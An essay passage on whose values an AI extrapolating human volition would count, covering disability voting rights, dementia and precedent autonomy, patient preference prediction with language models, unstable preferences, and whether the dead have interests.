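Unlike most babies, some adults with severe intellectual disabilities will never speak for themselves. They have also had decades to become attached to particular people, places and routines. Governments have to decide whether these adults may vote, and many have changed their rules over the past twenty years.

### The UN convention

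The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and governments must give them the support they need to use it. Article 29 guarantees their political rights, including the right to vote with help from a person of their choice.

In its *General comment No. 1* (2014), the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, interprets the two articles to mean that nobody may lose the vote for lack of mental ability, although neither article says so outright. The Committee distinguishes mental capacity, which is how well someone makes decisions, from legal capacity, which is the ability to hold rights and exercise them. Governments often remove a person's legal capacity because of a diagnosis, a decision that others think is bad, or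 a failed test of understanding. Munn's three questions about elections are a test of understanding.

The committee objects to such tests because officials give them only to disabled people and because nobody can accurately assess the inner workings of another mind. It concludes that a person's decision-making ability can never justify taking away her vote. A year earlier, in a case from Hungary, it had decided that this holds even if a judge assesses each person individually.

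The second complaint would also count against assessing whether a patient can consent to surgery. The committee accepts this and wants governments to end guardianship for medical decisions too. Its position had not softened by 2025, when it told North Korea to replace guardianship with supported decision-making (International Disability Alliance, 2025). But the committee treats children differently, keeping their best interests as a primary consideration, so its position doesn't solve Mráz's puzzle about why Chris should vote and Amy shouldn't.

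### What the European court allows

The European Court of Human Rights has not gone nearly as far. Its first major case on the subject was *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010). Kiss had manic depression, and a Hungarian court placed him under partial guardianship because he sometimes wasted money and was occasionally aggressive, although he looked after himself adequately. Hungary's constitution automatically denied the vote to everyone under guardianship, about 0.75% of the voting-age population. The European judges unanimously found a violation, because nobody had considered whether Kiss was able to vote. But they accepted, as Kiss did, that a country may try to restrict voting to people who can assess the consequences of their decisions.

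Hungary then told its judges to decide case by case whether people under guardianship could vote. The Council of Europe's *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* reports that only 23% of the people placed under partial guardianship in 2013 and 2014 kept the right to vote.

Denmark's automatic rule was much narrower, barring people from parliamentary elections only if a court had removed their legal capacity, usually to protect their money. This affected about 1,850 people, or 0.046% of the voting-age population. One of them, Martin Rosenlind, worked at a reception desk, read a newspaper and watched the news every morning and evening. He had asked for a guardian because he found it hard to manage his finances. From 2016 he could vote in local and European elections but not national ones.

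In *Strøbye and Rosenlind v. Denmark* (2021), the European court found no violation, partly because the rule affected so few people and partly because Denmark's parliament and courts had reviewed it thoroughly. The campaign group Inclusion Europe reports in *Voter suppression?* (2021) that the court's Grand Chamber rejected an appeal. Rosenlind could follow an election perfectly well, so the small number of people affected is a poor reason to give him. A change to Danish law had already taken effect in January 2019.

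Spain assessed people individually. Maria del Mar Caamaño Valle asked a court to extend her guardianship over her daughter M., who was about to turn 18, but to let M. keep the right to vote. The judge took that right away. He said he did so because other people could influence M. very easily and she didn't understand the consequences of voting, not because she knew little about politics. A higher court compared her intellectual ability to that of a child aged six to eight. In *Caamaño Valle v. Spain* (2021), the European court upheld the decision, with one judge dissenting. It held that countries may either let everyone vote or require voters to be able to choose freely, as long as they exclude only people who are really unable to do so.

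M. had already regained her vote when she lost this case, because in December 2018 Spain abolished exclusion on grounds of disability and restored the vote to everyone excluded on those grounds. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner put their number at nearly 100,000, roughly 0.3% of Spanish adults. Spain's individual hearings had therefore excluded a share of the population several times larger than Denmark's automatic rule did.

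The European Court of Human Rights has continued to reject broad automatic voting bans, as in *Anatoliy Marinov v. Bulgaria* (2022). France and Germany gave the vote to people under guardianship in 2019, but Strus-Wołos (2025) finds that the 27 EU countries still follow three policies. Some exclude these adults, some let them vote under certain conditions, and some give them full voting rights.

In *The Accuracy of Electoral Regulations* (2013), the political scientist Ludvig Beckman compared voting rules in all electoral democracies and found many different legal categories and vague procedures for applying them. He doubts that any restriction could avoid both misclassifying people and treating them arbitrarily, so he thinks giving every adult citizen the vote would be an improvement. In the United States, for example, *Defining and Assessing Capacity to Vote* (2007) found that nine state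 constitutions still barred "idiots" or insane people from voting. It also found that in seven states, people whom a court found incapacitated lost the vote with no chance to argue that they understood voting.

If a superintelligent AI did the classifying, it might make very few mistakes. That would weaken Beckman's argument and the UN committee's complaint that nobody can see into another mind. The committee's complaint about equality would remain, because even an accurate test treats disabled people unequally if only they have to take it.

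### Should a guardian cast the vote?

Restoring the vote does little for someone who can't choose a candidate even with help. In 2009 the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed that a surrogate, such as a guardian, vote on behalf of people with profound cognitive disabilities. If they have no vote, she wrote, "their interests are not weighed in the balance". Paul Lemmens, the dissenting judge in M.'s case, took up the idea. He argued that Spain had gone further than it needed to, because it could have let someone M. trusted vote as they believed M. would want.

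Critics complain that the guardian would have two votes. Nussbaum's supporters can reply that the guardian and the disabled person are two people, and that leaving one of them out breaks the rule of one person, one vote.

The complaint that a guardian would vote for her own party twice is harder to answer. Beckman mentions a similar worry in *Political Equality and the Disenfranchisement of People with Intellectual Impairments* (2007). Democracies exclude people with intellectual impairments partly because they might not vote on the basis of their own preferences. If a guardian filled in the ballot, the vote could easily reflect her preferences instead, and a secret ballot would prevent anyone from checking.

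Tomas Strøbye, the other man in the Danish case, described his experience of this in a statement that his mother read out in court. He said that for many years he'd had to share a single vote with her because she was his guardian. They hadn't always agreed on politics. He found it humiliating not to have a vote of his own, and letting his mother cast a second vote for him would hardly have changed that.

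Nussbaum could answer that Strøbye should have voted for himself, since she proposes surrogates only for people who can't vote even with support. But somebody would have to decide who those people are, which would bring back a test of capacity. People who failed it would still have a vote, but a surrogate would control it.

### Working out what someone wants

The UN committee prefers supported decision-making, in which a disabled person chooses people she trusts to help her understand her options and communicate her choice. She can refuse the help or end it at any time, and outsiders can challenge a supporter who ignores her wishes. Under this approach, M. would keep her vote, and because she was easy to influence, she would also be protected from threats and manipulation.

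Some people can't choose a supporter or express a view on the decision being made. If nobody can determine what they want after a serious effort, the committee requires a "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgment about their best interests. This comes close to the substitute decisions it condemns elsewhere, because another person makes the choice, but that person is supposed to ask what the individual would want. A doctor acting in a man's best interests might move him to a safer home, while someone interpreting his will might notice that he looks happy when he sees his old neighbours and leave him where he is.

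The legal scholar Skowron warns against assuming that the best interpretation is the true one. Interpreting someone can help shape what they want. If a woman's carers decide that she loves gardening, they will give her seeds, praise her tomatoes and take her to flower shows, and after a few years she may love gardening. A superintelligent AI looking after millions of people could make its interpretations come true in the same way.

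In 2009, the philosopher Anita Silvers and the legal scholar Leslie Francis described how a helper might find a person's own idea of the good. The helper watches what pleases and upsets the person in different settings and uses the patterns to build an account of what matters to her. The helper then tries out new options and revises the account according to how she responds. Silvers and Francis compare the helper's reasoning to an artificial leg, which does some of the work of walking while the wearer decides where to go. They also point out that everyone relies on parents, friends and books to work out an idea of the good.

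A person who helps someone with a cognitive impairment express their wishes may substitute their own without realising it. In facilitated communication, a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while the person types. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested the method by showing pictures to 12 autistic people and their helpers. None of the 12 typed the right answer when the helper hadn't seen the same picture, and some typed the name of a picture that only the helper had seen. The helpers had been writing the messages themselves but sincerely believed they hadn't.

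Silvers and Francis's method has a partial safeguard against a helper's mistakes, because the person can react to them. If a helper wrongly concludes that a man likes noisy cafés, he will cover his ears and try to leave. He has no similar way to reject a wrong conclusion about his views on foreign policy. The method is therefore much more reliable for daily life than for most government decisions.

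### If she could think faster, would it still be her?

In Yudkowsky's wording, CEV depends partly on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster". This would mostly extend abilities that M., who could give evidence in court, already had. But someone who has never used language would have to be given words, numbers and long-term plans for the first time, which raises the question of whether the result would still be that person's volition.

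In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan argues that someone continues to exist as long as enough of the same brain keeps supporting consciousness. On that view, a woman with a severe impairment could survive a treatment that gradually gave her an average adult's intelligence. But he also thinks that survival isn't all that matters. He imagines a 20-year-old with a fatal disease whose only cure would erase all his memories and radically change his personality. He would survive and probably live happily for decades, yet most of us can see why he might hesitate to take it.

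The patient hesitates because he has so little in common with the man who would wake up. The woman would have even less in common with her enhanced self if she had never formed a plan or thought about her own character. Even if she would become that person, the person's opinions might tell us very little about what she wants.

This argument might apply too widely, because Fred the hunter-gatherer and the economics professor would also have to change enormously during their extrapolation. But Fred starts with a language and with reasons he can give and question, so he could follow each lesson and sometimes object to it. A woman without language couldn't do this at the beginning, when the most important changes would happen. The difference is still one of degree, so designers would need a general rule about how much change is too much. They might stop extrapolating when a person's original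 wants no longer help explain the answers.

Disability scholars object to the idea that a disabled person's real will belongs to a non-disabled version of them. In a 1993 essay, the autistic activist Jim Sinclair told parents that no normal child was hidden behind their child's autism, and that wishing the autism away meant wishing for a different child. The philosopher Eva Kittay has written for many years about her daughter Sesha, who doesn't speak, needs help with almost everything, and loves music and the people around her. Kittay rejects descriptions of Sesha's life that consist only of what she can't do, and has strongly criticised McMahan for comparing people like Sesha with animals. But McMahan denies that we should judge how well someone's life is going by what is normal for the species. Although Kittay and McMahan disagree deeply about moral status, neither gives a reason to treat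 an imaginary non-disabled Sesha as the authority on what Sesha wants.

The reply has limits. Sinclair could write an essay about being autistic, but Sesha can't tell anyone whether she would like to speak. Many people with intellectual disabilities do want to do things they find difficult, such as handling money or travelling alone. Anderson (2012), in *Intellectual Disability and the Human Right to Vote*, uses the term "intellectual disability" for reduced abilities that come from both a person's impairment and their environment. An extrapolation could therefore change the environment before changing the person, for example by working out what a man would want if people understood his signs.

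### Three ways to count Rosa

Rosa is an imaginary woman of 34 who has had a severe intellectual disability since birth. She understands a few dozen words and uses about ten signs. She loves swimming and brass bands, pushes away carers who rush her, and waits at the window on Sundays for her brother Luis. She does not know what an election is, so she probably lacks López-Guerra's franchise capacity.

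An AI could model Rosa with an ordinary adult's abilities and work out what she would want. It could build an account of Rosa's values from her present likes and attachments, much as Silvers and Francis suggest. Or it could leave her own values out of the calculation and have others represent her interests.

| Question | Enhance and ask | Build from present likes | Represent interests only |
|---|---|---|---|
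| Should machines replace human carers if they are safer? | Depends on the enhanced woman's opinions | Not the carers she is attached to | Yes, if others think safety matters most |
| Should doctors prevent all intellectual disability in future? | An answer from a woman who no longer has one | No view on the policy | Depends on what others think a good life is |
| Should people settle other planets? | Probably a definite view | No view | Only if it affects her care |

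Enhancing Rosa gives the most answers, but it's doubtful that they are hers. The enhanced woman might find brass bands dull and be embarrassed by the signs. Her opinions would also depend on the education the AI gave her in its model, as an infant's would. But an infant will at least get some education and become some adult, whereas Rosa will never become the woman in the model unless somebody changes her brain.

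If the AI enhances everyone with an intellectual disability before asking whether to prevent disability, nobody it consults will have an intellectual disability. People who can't imagine enjoying Rosa's life will then decide whether there should be more lives like hers. The enhanced woman might remember being Rosa and defend that life, but she might instead see it as most non-disabled people would.

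If we build from Rosa's present likes, she has no view on most large questions. But the few views she does have could carry unusual weight under Yudkowsky's rules. She has wanted to see Luis every Sunday for decades, so the wish has little spread or muddle and is very close to her present self. The rules would heavily discount the enhanced woman's views, because they would be very distant from Rosa and would have a lot of spread, as different educations would produce different women. Making Rosa cleverer could therefore reduce her influence on the matters she cares about most.

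Rosa's present likes may reflect a narrow life. A man who has spent 40 years in an institution may scream when staff try to move him, then settle happily into a flat within a month. An AI that relied only on his behaviour on moving day would keep him in the institution for ever. It could correct this without giving him new abilities, by working out what he would want after living in both places. For Rosa, too, knowing more could mean having tried more things.

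Representing only Rosa's interests protects her on questions where she has no views, such as whether to take money from her care to fund a space programme. But it doesn't count her own values. If other people valued safety above everything, they might replace a carer she adores with a machine that never drops her. The UN committee rejects best-interests decisions for adults for this kind of reason.

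An AI could start from Rosa's own likes, broaden them with simulated experience, and use her interests only where her likes give no answer. She would then count in her own right on some subjects and rely on other people's care on the rest. She would not have an equal say on every subject, but the say she had would be her own, and it is doubtful that the enhanced woman's full set of opinions would be Rosa's.

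### Permanent unconsciousness and brain death

None of this works for someone who has permanently lost consciousness. People in a vegetative state sleep and wake but show no sign of awareness. A brain-dead person's brain has irreversibly stopped working, and most countries treat the person as legally dead even while a ventilator keeps the heart beating.

Doctors can easily miss awareness in people who can't move. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported on 241 patients with brain injuries who made no visible response to commands. When researchers asked them to imagine simple activities, brain scans or recordings of electrical activity showed that about a quarter were following the instructions. A designer should therefore count unresponsive patients unless the AI can establish that they have no awareness. If the AI could restore a patient's consciousness with her memories intact, she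 would be more like one of Yudkowsky's retrievable cryonics patients, and the AI could extrapolate from the wants she had before.

If the patient can't regain consciousness, she has no present likes to extrapolate from. Enhancing her would mean putting a new mind in a body that no longer has one. Any values the AI could attribute to her would have to come from her earlier life, so her claim to be included depends on whether past wishes still count.

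A baby with anencephaly is born without most of her brain, is thought never to become conscious, and usually dies within days. She has no earlier life from which an AI could infer her values. Her parents may love her and grieve for her, and the AI could count their wishes about how others treat her. But if it also gave her a share in the extrapolation, someone else would have to invent every value her share expressed.

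## Which wishes count when a person's values have changed or broken down?

Most people who develop dementia had settled values for decades before they fell ill. An AI extrapolating their volition could start from those earlier values or from what they want now, and the two sometimes conflict. Philosophers have argued about this conflict mostly through the case of a woman called Margo.

### Margo's earlier and present wishes

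In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described a woman named Margo who had Alzheimer's disease and lived at home with an attendant. She said she was reading mysteries, but her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and in her art class she painted much the same picture every time. She loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

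In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she ever got Alzheimer's, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Should her doctors give them to her?

Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in enjoying things, such as a sandwich or a song. Critical interests are interests in living a life that is good by one's own convictions, perhaps by raising children well or staying independent. People keep their critical interests even when they aren't thinking about them, such as when they are asleep. Dworkin thinks that if Margo believed years of dependence would spoil the life she had tried to lead, they could spoil it even if she enjoyed every day of them.

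Dworkin thinks we respect people's choices mainly because choosing lets them shape their lives according to their own character. He gives this more weight than the fact that people usually know what is good for them. Margo can no longer shape her life in this way, and she never revoked her earlier decision while she was able to make decisions of that kind, so it still stands. Under what Dworkin calls precedent autonomy, the wishes a person formed while competent have authority over what happens to them after they lose competence. He accepts that there might be other good reasons to give Margo the antibiotics, but says doing so would violate her autonomy.

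The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that the interests of the present patient should govern, so she would treat Margo's pneumonia. Many people take life a day at a time and have no overall plan that dementia could spoil. Those who sign such documents often know little about the illness and may expect misery that never comes. Margo can't change her mind as a competent patient could on finding an illness more bearable than she feared.

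In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, not just enjoy them. Someone who values an activity thinks it is worth caring about and that it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. She can think this without remembering her life as a whole. One of Jaworska's examples is a patient, Dr B, who cared a great deal about helping with a psychologist's research because he saw it as serious scientific work, but dismissed the games at his day centre as filler. Jaworska thinks carers should help such patients act on the values they have now. It is unclear from Firlik's description whether Margo still valued anything.

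### Which Margo would the AI extrapolate?

Dworkin's argument favours including the earlier Margo in the extrapolation base, but precedent autonomy covers only what she decided about her own future, not her opinions about taxes or religion. A simpler reason to keep those opinions is that someone who forgets why she opposes the death penalty hasn't necessarily changed her mind about it.

Dresser's argument is a reason to protect the present Margo's interests and not to let the earlier Margo's values override them. It doesn't establish that the present Margo has standing, since other people could look after her interests. Jaworska's argument goes further, because a patient who still values something has a value of her own that an AI could extrapolate, as it could with Dr B's respect for science.

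CEV starts from a person's current self, which seems to pick the present Margo. But the extrapolation then gives her more knowledge, which for someone with dementia would include knowledge of her own past. With her memories back, she would be much like the earlier Margo, except that she would also remember being content with dementia. This restored Margo could judge the document better than either the earlier or the present Margo. She might revoke it, or she might be even more determined that nobody should prolong such a life.

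One objection to restoring Margo is that it treats the healthy woman as the real one. In *The Person as Environmentally Integrated*, published in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2024), Matilda Carter criticises the habit of seeing every change after the onset of dementia as a loss of the authentic self. In a 2011 survey in Northern Ireland that she cites, 75% of adults agreed that the person you knew eventually disappears. But in a British study of people with early-stage dementia, most respondents reported little change in their identity. Carter also quotes Christine Bryden, who has dementia and describes a stronger sense of the present moment. A restored Margo would remember such moments but might no longer be able to experience the present in that way.

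The AI could instead count both Margos. If each got a full share, people with dementia would count twice, and so perhaps would anyone whose values had changed since they were 20. If the two split one share evenly, their opposing wishes about antibiotics would cancel out. But on most other subjects, only one of them has a view. For example, only the earlier Margo had opinions about government, and only the present one has a preference among her attendants. The AI could use whichever view exists and consult the restored Margo only where the two conflict.

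The choice affects general rules as well as Margo's own care. Suppose the AI had to decide whether documents like hers should be binding everywhere. Billions of healthy people could have a view, often based on fear of an illness they have never had, while people with advanced dementia could hardly form one. If the AI extrapolated only the present wishes of people with advanced dementia, they would be in the base but have almost no influence on a rule about their own lives. Restored patients would at least have experienced both health and dementia.

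### How well do relatives know what a patient wants?

Restoring Margo would be easy if her brain still held all her memories. If the disease has destroyed them, the AI would have to reconstruct her values from her letters and the accounts of people who knew her. Hospitals already attempt a small version of this through substituted judgment, in which someone makes the choice they think an incapacitated patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Dworkin and Dresser disagree about the moral claim, but the factual question is also hard to answer.

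Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies of how accurately relatives and other representatives predict patients' treatment choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, and their representatives tried to guess the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of people, the representatives were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them personally or had already discussed treatment with them.

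Later research is no more encouraging about such discussions. *I Wish I Knew* suggests that they only make representatives less likely to admit that they don't know.

A score of 68% is also less impressive than it sounds. Flipping a coin gets half of yes-or-no questions right on average, and always guessing the most common answer can do much better. If 68% of patients would refuse a treatment, someone who always guessed "refuse" would score 68% without knowing anything about the individual patients.

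### Can a computer do better?

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting a patient's choices from a large survey of people of similar age, sex and background. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* repeats the common objection that decisions about a patient should reflect her own values rather than correlations in the population.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, try to meet this objection with a language model fine-tuned on one person's own material, which could include her emails, blog posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. They discuss S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding. Her own writings might show that she would want it even if a survey showed that most young women like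 her would refuse it. The model would also estimate how strong and how certain her preferences were, and how far she would want her family to decide for her.

By April 2026 researchers had tested simpler systems, but nobody had fully built and tested this one, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

| Test | What the computer used | Result |
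|---|---|---|
| Starke and colleagues | Survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland | Up to 70.6% right about resuscitation |
| Cheng and colleagues | 28 earlier choices by each of 50 simulated cancer patients | About 70% right on 20 new choices |
| Sim and colleagues | Goals, ratings and feedback from 15 people | Matched 56 of 75 choices about resuscitation, or 75% |

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) compared three predictors. One used only facts such as age and sex, another used information likely to be in medical records, and the third added more about the person's preferences. All three predicted participants' preferences better than the participants' partners did.

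In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated simulated patients from the answers of real people who had had cancer. These simulated patients chose between treatments that differed in cost, side effects and expected survival. After seeing five of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted their choices correctly only 53% of the time. Seeing ten choices raised this to 64%, and further examples added little.

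The third test, reported in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), was a small workshop study that used GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best current systems could do. A predictor that learns from a person's writing would also have much more text to learn from for a retired journalist than for a farm worker who never used email.

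### From treatment choices to deep values

A system can predict a person's choice correctly without identifying the reason for it. Suppose two men would both refuse resuscitation, one because he believes God has set the hour of his death and the other because he wants to leave his savings to his daughter. A system could predict both refusals and still fail to predict their views on whether humanity should abolish ageing, which the religious man may oppose and the father may support.

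Errors also add up, because CEV needs a person's values on many subjects. Someone who is right 70% of the time about each of ten unrelated questions has less than a 3% chance of getting all ten right. This matters less for the total over billions of people, where random errors would largely cancel out but biased ones wouldn't. In a 2001 study, Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found that relatives' predictions tend to resemble what the relatives would want for themselves, so relying on them could replace the values of people with dementia with those of their families.

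Some researchers have tried to predict values more directly. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy. In that study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, and the model then matched about 69% of their answers to a social survey. The participants matched only about 81% of their own answers two weeks later, and the 85% figure is the model's 69% divided by that 81%.

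*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), however, found that showing language models 20 of a person's moral choices barely improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples predicted about 82% of choices correctly when people had to pick an option, so the examples contained useful information that the language models didn't use. But predicting how someone would allocate kidneys is much narrower than knowing what they think makes a life good.

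All these tests compare predictions with what people say now, which is the right comparison for substituted judgment but not for CEV. A perfect predictor of Fred's answers would predict that he will ask for box A. Nobody can check a prediction about the wiser Fred by asking him, because he doesn't exist. Hospitals face a milder version of this problem. A patient who recovers can say what she wanted, but her illness may have changed her mind.

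### Preferences that depend on the question

Healthy people's wishes are also less settled than these tests assume. In an experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better odds of surviving five years but carried a 10% risk of dying during or soon after the operation. When the researchers described the results as the number of people who would live, 18% of respondents chose radiation, compared with 44% when they described the same results as the number who would die.

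People may also adopt whatever answer a machine suggests. In the workshops run by Sim and colleagues, participants made each choice before they saw the AI's recommendation. Afterwards they said they agreed with it in 65 of 75 cases, but in nine of those they had first chosen the opposite. The AI's reasoning may have helped them see what they really wanted, or it may have persuaded them to choose something else. The same doubt would apply, on a much larger scale, to an AI that extrapolated people's values by explaining things to them.

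Arbital describes an even stranger kind of instability, in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Condorcet's three voters produced a cycle like this as a group, but here one person has it on his own. This could cost him money. If he had an onion slice, he might pay a penny to swap it for mushroom, another to swap that for pineapple, and a third to get the onion slice back.

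Arbital suggests four ways to help him:

- Give him what he would choose if he saw all three toppings at once.
- Measure which topping he would enjoy most and offer him that.
- Let him choose for himself and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.
- Work out what he would ask for after learning that his preferences go round in a circle.

If the last answer depends heavily on how you explain his circular preferences to him, Arbital suggests going back to one of the other three. It would be less helpful to refuse to deal with him because he is inconsistent, or to give him green peppers because you like them.

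These methods can give different results. He might pick onions from the full menu but enjoy mushrooms most, so the designers would still have to choose which method to use. Letting him choose is safest when the choice affects only his dinner. That doesn't help when the AI has to set one rule for everybody and his preferences about that rule are circular.

Arbital also calls it unhelpful to give a vegetarian pepperoni because it would taste best to him. This is close to Dworkin's point that a good life is more than enjoyment. But Arbital's vegetarian still holds his principles. Suppose instead that a man who avoided meat for 50 years now has dementia and happily takes sausages from his neighbour's plate. His enjoyment favours the sausages, but what he would say after an explanation favours his old principles, provided the extrapolation restores his reasons for them.

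### Wishes that come and go with illness

Some people's values change repeatedly. Ines is an imaginary woman with bipolar disorder who is manic for about three months a year. She wants an AI to change human life slowly when she is well, but to remake everything at once when she is manic.

Averaging her wishes over the year would give nine months for caution and three against, leaving her with half the influence of someone who was cautious all year. But Ines may be clear about which of her wishes should count. In a British survey of 565 people with bipolar disorder, Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) found that 82% supported documents in which a person asks for treatment during a future episode even if she refuses it at the time. Most supporters said illness distorted their thinking.

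If Ines wouldn't want her manic wishes to count, Yudkowsky would leave them out for the same reason he would leave out Fred's hatred. The AI should then give her full weight as a precaution.

When manic, Ines might want to leave out her other wishes, because she thinks they belong to a timid woman who never dares to do anything. The AI can't settle this just by calling one of these states an illness. It could check whether the manic wishes depend on a mistake, such as a belief that none of her plans can fail. If they do, they should disappear once she knows more. If she would still want rapid change after giving up every false belief, that wish may be as much hers as her caution is.

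Other illnesses don't come and go so neatly. When Jacinta Tan and colleagues (2003) interviewed young women with anorexia, one said that her whole personality would be different if the illness vanished. Someone like her may consistently want to be thin, with very little muddle, so we can't use muddle to identify which wishes come from illness. One can argue that her illness produced the wish and that she would reject it after recovery, but neither claim means that she contradicts herself.

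### When should muddle cost someone influence?

Some contradictory wishes deserve less weight. If someone makes a muddled demand for a banana and will complain whether or not they get it, giving the demand more weight wouldn't help them. But wishes can contradict each other for many reasons. A patient may change her answer about surgery because the doctor described it differently, because she has learned something, or because she sees merit on both sides. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in ways that are hard to predict. Some may have found, as Dresser expected, that illness wasn't what they had imagined.

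Discounting every kind of muddle would also reward dogmatism. It would give more weight to the wishes of a fanatic who has never doubted his creed than to those of a thoughtful woman who keeps changing her mind about it. An AI should therefore first try to resolve a person's contradictions by supplying missing facts, comparing different ways of putting the question, and asking which of her wishes she would stand by. It should discount only the muddle that remains after those steps.

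Yudkowsky's rules would not necessarily treat people who are ill as lesser members, because muddle counts against a volition only on the subject where it occurs. If a woman with dementia contradicts herself about where she wants to live, her wishes about whether her daughter should visit could still count fully. Healthy people would also lose influence on subjects where they contradict themselves. This differs from the laws that took away a person's vote on every issue because of a diagnosis. Yudkowsky also strongly dislikes giving more weight to wiser and kinder people, because he thinks it "smacks of disenfranchisement".

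A rule that never mentions illness could still take much more influence from the ill than from the healthy, even if nobody decided that the ill should count for less. Suppose that each person starts with 100 points of influence, spread evenly over ten subjects, and loses the points for any subject on which their wishes are hopelessly muddled. A healthy man who is muddled on one subject would keep 90 points, while a woman with dementia who is muddled on seven would keep 30.

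The designers could avoid this by letting people move unused points to other subjects, much as Bostrom's parliamentary model would. If the woman could move her 70 unused points to the three subjects on which her wishes are clear, the AI could ignore her contradictory demands and she would still have as much total influence as anyone else. She might then have more influence over her daughter's visits than a healthy person who had to divide 100 points among ten subjects.

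## Can the dead have a claim to be counted?

When someone like Margo dies, the conflict between her earlier and present wishes ends, because she no longer has any present ones. But she may have wanted things that haven't happened yet. Perhaps she hoped that her daughter would keep the family house, or that nobody would publish her letters. Yudkowsky leaves her out of the extrapolation base, partly because the dead can't object. A short argument from widely held views would bring her back in:

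1. People have interests in what happens after they die.
2. Later events can frustrate those interests.
3. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
4. So the dead should have a say in decisions that affect their interests.

Bengtson (2020) argues from similar premises in *Dead People and the All‐Affected Principle* that anyone who accepts the all-affected principle must include dead people in democratic decisions. Philosophers have mostly debated whether the dead have posthumous interests, meaning interests that events after their death can satisfy or frustrate.

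### Can anything harm someone who no longer exists?

In about 300 BC, the Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it hasn't come, and once it has come we don't exist. In *Posthumous Harm*, a survey of the debate, Heathwood (2025) applies the same reasoning to everything that happens after a death. If Zed wanted to be cremated and the undertaker buries him instead, on this view the burial can't harm Zed, because he no longer exists.

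People can suffer misfortunes they never feel, so the fact that Zed can't feel anything isn't enough to rule out a claim. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. He never finds out, yet many people think this is bad for him.

The deceived man exists while his friends are laughing, but Zed doesn't exist when the undertaker buries him. The philosopher Ernest Partridge thought this was decisive. "Nothing happens to the dead", he wrote in 1981, because nobody is left to have interests. His objection relies on the principle that something can be bad in itself for a person at a given time only if the person exists then. The cause can come before the person exists. If a company dumps toxic waste near a house where a boy is born two years later, the waste can still make him ill, but he exists while he is ill.

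In 1984 George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg replied that the harm is done to the person as he was when alive. *How to conceive the dignity of the dead?* explains that Pitcher distinguished between describing Zed as he is now, perhaps decaying in a grave, and describing him as he was when alive. The burial makes it true of the living Zed that he wanted something he was never going to get.

Heathwood gives an example to show that this needn't involve changing the past. Mia announces that she is smoking the last cigarette of her life. If she smokes again in five years, today's cigarette wasn't her last. The later cigarette settles whether her announcement was true, but it does nothing else to today's cigarette. Similarly, Scarre (2013), in *The vulnerability of the dead*, imagines a father who brings up his children to defend his religion. If they abandon it as soon as he dies, his efforts were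 futile all along, though nobody could have known it.

It is harder to say when Zed is worse off. Philosophers have given four main answers, and each has an awkward consequence.

| When is Zed worse off? | Who suffers the harm? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| While he wants cremation | The living Zed | He seems perfectly well at the time |
| When the undertaker buries him | Something that outlasts him, such as his interests | It isn't clear why harm to that thing is harm to Zed |
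| When the undertaker buries him | Zed, although he doesn't exist | A harm happens with nobody there to suffer it |
| At no particular time | Zed | Other harms, such as headaches, plainly happen at a time |

Most defenders of posthumous harm say that Zed is worse off while he still wants cremation. In the 1970s Feinberg said that the interests themselves were the victims, but he gave up this view because it made each interest sound like a little person.

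The philosopher James Stacey Taylor denies that frustrating people's interests after they die affects their lives. He accepts that later events can settle whether earlier statements were true, as with Mia's cigarette, but he thinks Pitcher and Feinberg still have to show that harm works the same way. Heathwood believes they can, because if having a frustrated desire is bad for a person in itself, then whatever makes it true that Zed's desire was a frustrated one also makes it true that he was worse off.

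Taylor can reject this because he is a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for people in themselves. The dispute therefore depends heavily on what makes a life go well. But philosophers can't simply settle that question first, because their views about the dead can affect how they answer it. Mark Overvold thought that getting what one wants is good for a person, but he found posthumous harm so implausible that he changed his theory to rule it out.

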